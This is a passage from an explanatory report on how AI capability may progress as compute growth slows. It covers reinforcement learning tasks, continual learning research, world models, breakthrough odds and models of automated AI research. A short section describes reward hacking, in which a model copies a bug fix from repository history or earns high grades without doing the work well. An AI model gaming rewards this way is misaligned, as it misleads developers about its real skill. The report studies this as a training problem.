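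Tasks also have to match the model's ability. If a model solves a task 2 percent of the time, 16 attempts have a 28 percent chance of producing at least one success to learn from. At 0.1 percent, the chance is only 1.6 percent, and most of the compute is wasted. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 to 3 percent of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent. Each improvement in the model therefore makes some existing tasks useless and creates demand for harder ones, which take more expertise to write. But a better model can also start to solve some tasks that were previously impossible. Developers can also use earlier models to prepare new environments, as Cursor does.

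#### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, which may not be what the developer wanted. NIST, the US standards institute, defines reward hacking as models settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find a later version of the code in the repository's history and copy the fix. Reinforcement learning then makes copying more likely, and the measured success rate rises without any gain in programming skill.

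Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of a training task. Models had become less prone to it over the previous year, but builders still had to revise their graders many times. These revisions add to the cost of every new task and are particularly difficult when there is no exact answer to compare with.

#### Work that is hard to check or repeat

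Even in programming, tests show whether code works but not whether it is well designed. For essays, business plans or research proposals, developers can have another language model grade the work against a list of criteria, but the model being trained may learn to get high grades without doing the work well.

Repeating long tasks takes a lot of compute. If one attempt takes ten hours, a group of 16 attempts takes 160 hours of model time, and a pass-or-fail check on each attempt still provides at most 16 bits of information in total. Developers cannot repeat some work under the same conditions, such as negotiating with a particular customer or running a company for a year. They can build simulations, but the quality of the simulation then limits the quality of the training.

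These limits would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks reliably carried over to other work, but the results are mixed. After training on the same mathematics problems, Qwen and Google's Gemma model both improved in mathematics, but on many tasks in other subjects one improved while the other got worse. OpenAI's work for the mathematical olympiad included methods for tasks that are hard to check, which suggests that developers can widen the range of tasks they train on. In early 2026, demand for new training tasks was growing fastest in office work, such as updating customer records and building spreadsheets, where at least part of the result can be checked.

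### How much of the boost remains in late 2026

AI companies probably can't scale up reinforcement learning much further without substantially raising total training costs. xAI presented a chart in July 2025 suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In November 2025, Ord estimated that the field had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling total training costs. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind xAI and might get one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from further tenfold increases.

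Reinforcement learning was still producing gains at the start of 2026. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credited it with major recent improvements and called it the laboratories' main focus. A month later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reported a 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning on the same base model, so that post-training used more compute than pre-training had. For the later Composer 2.5, additional training and reinforcement learning made up 85 percent of the compute. Cursor builds on other developers' base models, so its figures are weak evidence about companies that pay for their own pre-training. They do show that a developer already using half its compute this way has little room to increase it, because with total compute fixed, going from half to 85 percent is only a 1.7-fold increase.

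Once reinforcement learning has caught up, the next tenfold increase in its compute would take about 17 months if training compute grew fivefold a year, and almost six years if it grew 1.5-fold. The tenfold increase between o1 and o3 took four months. Ord estimates that each tenfold increase improves performance about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

In the earlier example of a slowdown, a tenfold efficiency gain like the one from early reasoning models would cover the shortfall for about 23 months. But that gain is already part of the faster rise in the ECI since 2024, so it cannot also offset a slowdown that begins in 2027. Developers would need training recipes with higher ceilings, good graders for more kinds of work, or ways to reason at length with less compute. All three can improve without larger training runs, although finding better recipes takes experiments,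 and the ones Khatri and colleagues ran used four times as much compute as their longest run.

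## Learning after deployment and other proposed new approaches

Better data, architectures and reinforcement learning all leave the usual routine in place, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its parameters and releases it. Some researchers think AI needs a different routine, in which models keep learning after release or learn mainly from acting in the world instead of from text. No one has measured an efficiency gain from any of these proposals at frontier scale, so forecasters have to judge them on small experiments and on how often comparable changes have happened before.

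### Why new learning overwrites old knowledge

Continual learning means picking up new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones. Neural networks are bad at it. If a developer trains a finished model only on new material, its performance on earlier tasks can collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks over 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still affects large language models.

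Forgetting happens because the same parameters serve many tasks, and training on a new task adjusts them to reduce error on that task alone. Suppose a model with two parameters outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to answer 1 for the input (1, 0) with the parameters (1, 0). It must then learn to answer 0 for the input (0.8, 0.6), where its current answer is 0.8. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves the parameters to (0.36, −0.48), which corrects the new answer but lowers the old one from 1 to 0.36. The parameters (1, −1.33) would have given both correct answers, so two parameters were enough for both tasks.

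Some forgetting is less serious than it looks. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that a model can stop applying its knowledge to a task without losing that knowledge, and that developers can get the model to apply it again. The survey also reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on supplied examples, because the model learns from its own attempts and stays closer to its earlier behaviour.

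### Replay, protected parameters and added capacity

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. In the two-parameter model, alternating between the two tasks leads to (1, −1.33). Hou and colleagues cite a study of models with up to 10 billion parameters in which mixing in a small share of the original text and using a suitable learning rate kept the losses on old material close to negligible. Replay requires the developer to keep the old data and spend compute on it again.

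Another remedy protects the parameters that matter most to old tasks. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation (2017) adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here θᵢ* is a parameter's value after training on the old task, Fᵢ measures how strongly the old task depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the old task depends only on w₁, so the penalty holds w₁ at 1 and training moves w₂ to −1.33. A large model has learned so many things that most of its parameters probably matter to at least one of them, which leaves less room for new learning.

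Developers can also add parameters for the new material and leave the old ones unchanged. LoRA, a popular method, adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes a more selective approach for models with a large bank of memory slots. Training changes only the slots that the new facts activate unusually strongly. When models learned the same number of new facts with each method, their scores on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11 percent with sparse memory finetuning, 71 percent with LoRA, and 89 percent when all the parameters were trained.

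### Nested Learning and Hope

Google's best-known proposal has different parts of the model learn at different speeds. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe an ordinary transformer as having only two speeds. Attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward layers never change after training. Their model, Hope, has a chain of feed-forward blocks, each with its own update interval C. After every C tokens, a block adjusts its parameters θ using the gradients it has accumulated:

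$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \sum_{t=i-C}^{i} \eta_t \nabla L(\theta; x_t)$$

Here η is the learning rate. Over 100,000 tokens, a block that updates every 500 tokens does so 200 times, and one that updates every 50,000 tokens does so twice. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still hold it. Hope also replaces attention with a small memory network that produces its own learning targets and changes as the model reads.

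Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope from scratch at two sizes and compared it with transformers and several other designs, including Titans, an earlier Google model with a similar memory:

| Model | Eight language tests, 760 million parameters | Eight language tests, 1.3 billion parameters | Six recall tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| Titans | 51.7 | 56.8 | 38.3 |
| Hope | 52.3 | 58.0 | 40.4 |

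The figures are average scores. Hope did best on the language tests, but the transformer was still much better at finding exact details in a text. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention roughly matched the transformer at finding details in long texts.

To test continual learning, the team converted Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters into Hope models and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. These models learned new categories of text better than models trained with elastic weight consolidation or ordinary Llama models given examples in the prompt. In another test, models learned two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The ordinary model forgot most of what it had learned, while a Hope model with three extra memory levels translated almost as well as the ordinary model did when it learned each language separately.

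Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a model with limited capacity has to forget something to make room for new information. Their largest training run from scratch used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/640,000 of the compute used for Grok 4. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts Hope's self-modifying memory to images, reports that the updates were unstable until the researchers limited the size of each update.

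#### A model that "sleeps"

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), the strongest follow-up, shares some of the same researchers and adds periods in which the model takes in no new text. Before a fast block overwrites its contents, the model adds a small set of parameters to the next slower block. It trains only those parameters, so that its outputs after the update match its outputs before it. The model then writes study material about what it has read, a stage called "dreaming". Reinforcement learning rewards material that improves a copy of the model when the copy is trained on it.

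One test measured how well a model answered questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see:

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passages themselves | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that writes study material | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep with dreaming | 48.9% | 46.2% |

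Most of the improvement came from the study material, and the full method beat SEAL by only two or three points. Gains elsewhere were also modest. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 69.0 percent on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, against 68.1 percent with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. The 200 passages were single paragraphs, perhaps 40,000 tokens in all, so the test provides little evidence about learning over months.

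### The case for learning on the job

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can repeat many times. Patel thinks this explains why models have improved more slowly at using websites than at coding, even though the results of website tasks are easy to check. Amazon, for example, would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Models deployed across the economy encounter plenty of work that nobody can replay, along with their own mistakes, but learn nothing lasting from it.

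If models could learn from this experience, their use would supply more training data as the number of users grew. That could raise the yearly rate of improvement instead of giving a single jump. It would also ease the shortage of human-written text and reduce the cost of building practice tasks.

The learning would take compute, though. By the usual approximation, training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating it. Patel puts inference at 30 to 50 percent of a laboratory's compute. At 40 percent, training once on every token would take 120 percent of the laboratory's compute, so the laboratory would have to choose what to learn from. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that for long texts, one update of all the parameters takes less compute, about as much as generating 1.2 times as many tokens as the text contains. Even at that rate, training on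 every token would take about half of the laboratory's compute.

*CLaaS* (2026) presents a working system of this kind. It stores agents' recent attempts, trains on them in the background and loads the new parameters into the running model. A company might still hesitate to use such a system. Transformer points out that malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and Gabe Goodhart of IBM says people trust today's models partly because they behave the same from day to day.

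### The case that long context is enough

The opposing view is that a model doesn't need to change its parameters if it can keep everything relevant in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. As Patel himself describes the argument, an employee may need six months to become productive, so perhaps a model could keep six months of experience in its context.

An employee who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words on each of 125 working days would accumulate about 5 million tokens, not counting images and video. Several companies offer context windows of 1 to 2 million tokens. In the hypothetical 60-layer model described earlier, 5 million tokens would take about 1.2 terabytes of memory with grouped-query attention and 300 gigabytes with latent attention. Providing that much memory for each user would be expensive but not absurd.

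Patel replies that stored context cannot keep growing as a model learns from more users, and that compressing experience into parameters helps a learner generalise. He also cites a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that models trained on short contexts can do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones.

A cheaper option is for the model to write notes and look them up later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that notes from one agent also helped agents built on other models. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, although one recent model, Kimi K2.5, still brought up notes where they weren't relevant. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert goes further and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from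 human learning. The best evidence for his view is that the ECI has risen quickly even though the parameters of frontier models stayed fixed after release. However, the ECI's benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do without prior experience in a job, rather than what it can do after six months of that experience.

#### What came of Anthropic's predictions

Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

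Whether that has happened depends on the definition. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts updates to an agent's stored notes and tools as well as to its parameters, and by that standard there has been clear progress. If only parameter updates count, Douglas's prediction has not come true on the public evidence, though Anthropic may have unpublished results. No leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that keeps updating its parameters from everyday use. The research also looks unfinished. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) still calls for studies of how to make notes and parameter updates work together.

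### World models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. He thinks a system needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the system's own actions would change. His design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of a scene instead of every pixel or word, so it can ignore details that don't matter. An agent could then try out actions in the model before taking them, and would need less trial and error in the real world.

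Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the main evidence so far, a robot that used Meta's V-JEPA 2 to move objects on command without having seen them before. Planning with such models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks, and LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying to extend it.

Language models are often unreliable when a task has many steps, but they carry out many long and complicated tasks without supervision, which counts against the strongest claims about what they cannot do. LeCun's case is more persuasive for robotics, where written descriptions are a poor substitute for practice. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel likewise argues that robots mainly lack a good learning algorithm, since people can learn to operate today's machines remotely with very little training. But neither argument is evidence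 that a world model would raise scores on the mostly text-based tests that forecasters track.

### Agents that learn from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

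Sutton also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units. Published tests of the algorithm mainly address a different problem, a network's gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new. They don't establish that it can preserve old knowledge in a large language model.

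The sleep experiments give some evidence against the claim about synthetic data, since study material the model wrote produced most of the gain. But those experiments tested facts from short passages, and Sutton's objection is about learning to act in a world too complex to simulate. The slow progress on websites fits his view better. Learning from experience also isn't enough on its own. Waymo's driving system has covered over 200 million miles, while a person can learn to drive in about 50 hours.

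### Putting odds on a breakthrough

None of these approaches has a trend to extrapolate, but a forecaster can count how often advances of similar size have occurred. If they arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

The result depends on which advances count. The table covers the 14 years from 2013 to 2026. It starts just after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, because starting the count with a famous success would inflate the rate. The gain sizes are the rough estimates given earlier.

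| Advances that count | Number in 14 years | Chance in four years | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gain and a steeper curve: the transformer | 1 | 25% | 13% |
| Tenfold gain: the transformer and reasoning training | 2 | 44% | 25% |
| About threefold gain, even on only some tasks: those two, Chinchilla's rebalancing, mixture-of-experts models and instruction tuning | 5 | 76% | 51% |

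The two-year column allows for the delay between a paper and its use in frontier models. The transformer appeared in 2017 and GPT-3 three years later, while Kimi K2 used the optimiser Muon about a year after its publication in 2024. With a typical delay of two years, a currently unpublished idea would have to appear by the end of 2028 to be used in frontier models by the end of 2030. The four-year column also includes ideas already published, such as Nested Learning, that might work at scale.

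The estimate ranges from 13 to 76 percent depending on the choice of list and delay. Even the middle list has only two events, too few to determine the true rate precisely, and a 95 percent interval for that rate implies a chance of anywhere from 7 to 87 percent in four years. The pace could also change, since more people now work on AI but slower compute growth would limit their experiments.

These are the odds for any advance of a given size, and the odds for a particular one are lower. Continual learning has gone 35 years without a full solution, and a forecaster could estimate its odds from that record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not yet happened, gives a chance of n/(m + n + 1) over the next n years after m years without success. For the next four years, that is 4/40, or 10 percent. But research effort has grown enormously. If researchers do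 as much work in the next four years as in the previous 35, the same rule gives 35/71, or about 49 percent.

One breakthrough would also not be enough for long. In the earlier example of a slowdown, developers would need a tenfold gain about every two years to keep covering the shortfall, but the middle list has only one every seven years.

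## How forecasters model algorithmic progress when compute slows

Forecasters can model how the overall rate of algorithmic progress depends on the resources that go into research, even though they cannot predict which breakthrough will come next. The earlier slowdown example assumed that efficiency would keep improving threefold a year even after annual compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold. If research itself needs growing compute, efficiency would also improve more slowly, and the slowdown would be deeper.

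### The ideas production function

Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard formula from the economics of innovation, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experimental compute (the compute spent on testing research ideas), and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much faster efficiency improves with more experimental compute. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is smaller, the rate less than doubles, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same amount of research raises efficiency by the same percentage every year, but if β is above 0, each further 1% gain takes more research than the last.

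Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

$$g_A = \frac{\theta\,E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means λg_E = βg_A, where g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute. Therefore

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

In this model, efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only while experimental compute keeps growing. If that compute levelled off, efficiency would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

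### From compute growth to time horizons

In the earlier formula for the growth of the time horizon, write g_Y for that growth rate, g_C for the growth rate of training compute and s for how strongly the horizon responds to compute. Substituting the result for efficiency gives

$$g_Y = s\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E\right)$$

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that companies divide their research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Both kinds then grow at the same rate g as the total, so

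$$g_Y = s\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If λ/β was also constant, s must have been constant too. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the horizon's.

In the earlier example, fivefold compute growth and threefold efficiency growth imply that λ/β is ln 3/ln 5, or about 0.68. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold, efficiency growth eventually falls to 1.5^0.68, or about 1.3-fold. Effective compute then grows about twofold a year, instead of the 4.5-fold it would grow if efficiency growth stayed threefold. Capability then advances at about a quarter of its old speed.

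Efficiency growth would fall to that level gradually. If λ is 1, the formula puts efficiency growth at about 1.7-fold a year after one year of slower compute growth and 1.5-fold after two. If λ is 0.5, the same decline takes twice as long. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this delay because it lasts only months when compute is growing fast, but in a severe slowdown it would keep efficiency growth higher for the first few years.

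#### What the Llama and Qwen models can test

If s is constant, the time horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic axes, as it roughly did for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 results from the two families. It explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95 percent after they adjusted for the larger Llama models' shortage of data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

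They don't consider this evidence decisive, since it covers only two families and the line bends slightly at the top. It also tests only the half of the model that describes how the horizon responds to training compute with algorithms held fixed, not whether better algorithms depend on more experiments. The historical record can't settle that second question either, because compute grew steadily throughout, so nobody could observe what happens when it slows.

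#### Projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards.

AI systems would then reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Reaching 80 percent reliability on those tasks would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the slight bend in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays are longer, and 50 percent reliability on week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

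METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms will partly offset the slowdown.

The projected dates are also based on a horizon that doubles about every seven months. If it now doubles every four months, as the recent rise in the ECI suggests, AI systems will pass more of the milestones before compute growth slows, and the delays will be shorter.

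### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The model's most questionable assumption is that compute is the only input to research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour L by replacing E^λ with (E^(1−α)L^α)^λ, where α is labour's weight. For OpenAI, they use an α of 0.67 and a λ/β of 0.95, both from earlier work, and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, which they regard as a small change.

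Labour matters more in a steeper slowdown, especially if companies hire quickly. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The table applies these values to the earlier example:

| Assumption | Efficiency growth before | Efficiency growth after | Effective compute growth after | Speed of progress after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth does not depend on compute | 3× | 3× | 4.5× | 56% |
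| Research needs compute and labour, staff grows 2.5-fold | 3.0× | 2.0× | 3.1× | 41% |
| Research needs compute and labour, staff grows 1.6-fold | 2.2× | 1.5× | 2.3× | 34% |
| Research needs only compute | 3× | 1.3× | 2.0× | 25% |

The last column compares the pace of progress with the pace before the slowdown. If staff grows 2.5-fold, efficiency triples, matching the historical gain, but companies could hardly sustain that hiring for long. If a shortage of money caused the slowdown, hiring would probably slow as well.

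#### Measuring substitution

Every row that includes labour depends on an assumption about how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, cost-minimising companies use σ percent more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and extra labour can make up for fixed compute without limit, whereas when σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits how much extra labour can help.

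The table shows what happens to research effort if compute stays fixed and labour grows, starting from equal amounts of the two with equal weights:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

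But researchers may need experiments close to the size of frontier models, and those take more compute as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. They defined this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant that reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

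The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute that year and final training runs only 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over time. The near-frontier estimate is especially fragile because the assumption fixes the number of experiments that a company can run, which should vary.

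The estimate with raw compute is not robust either. It dropped to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. The 0.89 estimate would make labour and compute mild complements.

In the near-frontier version, the compute needed for each experiment grows more slowly if training runs do. A slowdown that affects research and training compute equally therefore leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. Algorithmic progress might then slow less than the main model of Whitfill and colleagues predicts, even if labour cannot replace experiments at all.

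### The compute behind past innovations

A different approach is to measure how much compute researchers used for earlier discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used for all the experiments in the original paper and estimated the capacity of the hardware they ran on.

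Many of the experiments were small. Training all the models in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, needed about 600 times the transformer paper's hardware capacity.

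Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that only very tight limits would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

The study probably understates how much compute research takes. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed laboratories did not publish. It also counts all innovations equally, so half of them could account for much more or much less than half of the gain. On the other hand, researchers with less compute could have run smaller tests and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

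Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, about a four-thousandth of the compute for the largest training run projected for late 2026. A leading company would easily have enough compute for any one such experiment, but might not have enough to run as many as it needs. If each innovation required 2.5 times as much compute every year, and experimental compute grew only 1.5-fold, the number of innovations a company could test would shrink by about 40 percent a year. Researchers may instead have used more compute because they had it, in which case a slowdown would do less harm.

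### When AI systems do the research

So far these models treat research labour as people, whose number grows slowly. But AI systems now do a growing part of the work, and a company can run more of them whenever its algorithms improve. Better algorithms would then supply more research labour, which would produce still better algorithms, and this is the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion.

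Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the number a company can run on fixed hardware is proportional to its algorithmic efficiency A. If labour were the only input to research, substituting A for E in the ideas production function would give

$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Forecasters call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r. Growth speeds up as A rises if r is above 1, but progress continues at a slowing rate if r is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows.

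Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after AI research was fully automated, and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

If research also needs compute, and compute is fixed, acceleration requires a stricter condition, αr > 1, where α is the weight for labour. The OpenAI values used above give 0.67 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64, so progress would fade even with fully automated research. With the same α and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, αr would run from about 0.8 to 1.3, so progress could either fade or accelerate. If σ is below 1, acceleration could not last unless ideas became easier to find as research advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

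*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI adds to research. Cheaper systems supply more work, and more capable ones take over tasks that only people could do before. The paper's analysis omits limits on training and experimental compute by design, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion apply only if those limits do not constrain progress.

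#### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

Full automation is not necessary for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and compute. They express the condition as a product of three numbers:

$$r \times u \times k > 1$$

Here r is again the returns to research effort, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and k is the number of ECI points a company gains when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

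They set r at 1, because efficiency and the inputs to research both seem to have tripled each year. Data on past models give a k of about 6.5. The threshold for u is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. At that level, each new ECI point adds just enough research effort to produce the next one.

Nobody has measured u directly. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Spreading the fourfold gain over 16 points gives

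$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes people's work, which is only one part of research effort. Using the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey of technical workers would give about 4 percent.

The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, which is less than 9. But with a k of 6.5, a tenfold gain would by itself add 15 ECI points a year, slightly more than the index has risen from all causes, so a rate that high is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation.

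AI's contribution matters even below the threshold. At 9 percent per point, the model implies that a lasting increase in research effort from outside, such as more staff, eventually has a little over twice its direct effect. The same feedback makes a slowdown worse, because when compute grows more slowly, AI systems improve more slowly and add less to research.

AI's contribution has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the point where the feedback sustains itself. However, spending more on AI agents that do research can quickly stop helping. In a METR test on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress once they had spent a few thousand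 dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 per 1 percent speedup.

When METR surveyed forecasters in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8 percent.

### Progress with a tenth of the compute

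The AI Futures Model is a simulation of AI development by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 2026 version compares two companies at the same level of capability. One freezes its R&D compute, and the other cuts it to a tenth before freezing it, with equal cuts to training, experiments and AI researchers. In the median simulation, the second company takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

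Simpler calculations give quite different answers. Multiplying all the training compute a company has ever used by its latest algorithmic efficiency suggests that the cut would slow progress by about half or less. That estimate is too optimistic, because a new algorithm improves only the training that happens after its discovery. Treating the cut as the loss of nine-tenths of past training compute is too pessimistic, since the company keeps its existing models.

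The revised simulation lets effective compute M build up over time. If T is the training compute that a company uses each year, then

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = A\,T$$

Now compare the two companies at the same M, and suppose that the smaller one progresses N times more slowly. Its growth rate is AT/M, as it is for the larger company, so with a tenth of T it must have 10/N times the algorithmic efficiency. It therefore has to look for harder ideas, and has only a tenth of the experimental compute to do it with. Putting both effects into the ideas production function gives

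$$N = 10^{\lambda}\left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = 10^{(\lambda+\beta)/(1+\beta)}$$

With β = 1 and λ = 0.68, which fits the ratio in the earlier example, N is about 7. N falls to about 5 (10^0.68) if ideas barely get harder to find, and approaches 10 if they get harder to find very quickly.

The result assumes that experiments depend heavily on compute and that AI labour cannot easily replace them. The forecasters set the strength of this dependence by polling AI researchers. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving today. The true slowdown could be somewhat larger, because companies in the simulation never have to restart training from scratch.

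A sudden tenfold cut in compute is also much harsher than slower growth, which leaves companies with all the compute they already have. The two companies in the comparison differ in how much compute they have, not in how fast it grows. The simulation therefore doesn't directly estimate the effect of a slowdown, but it supports the view that algorithms alone would not keep progress at its old speed.

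### How an advance could revive spending on compute

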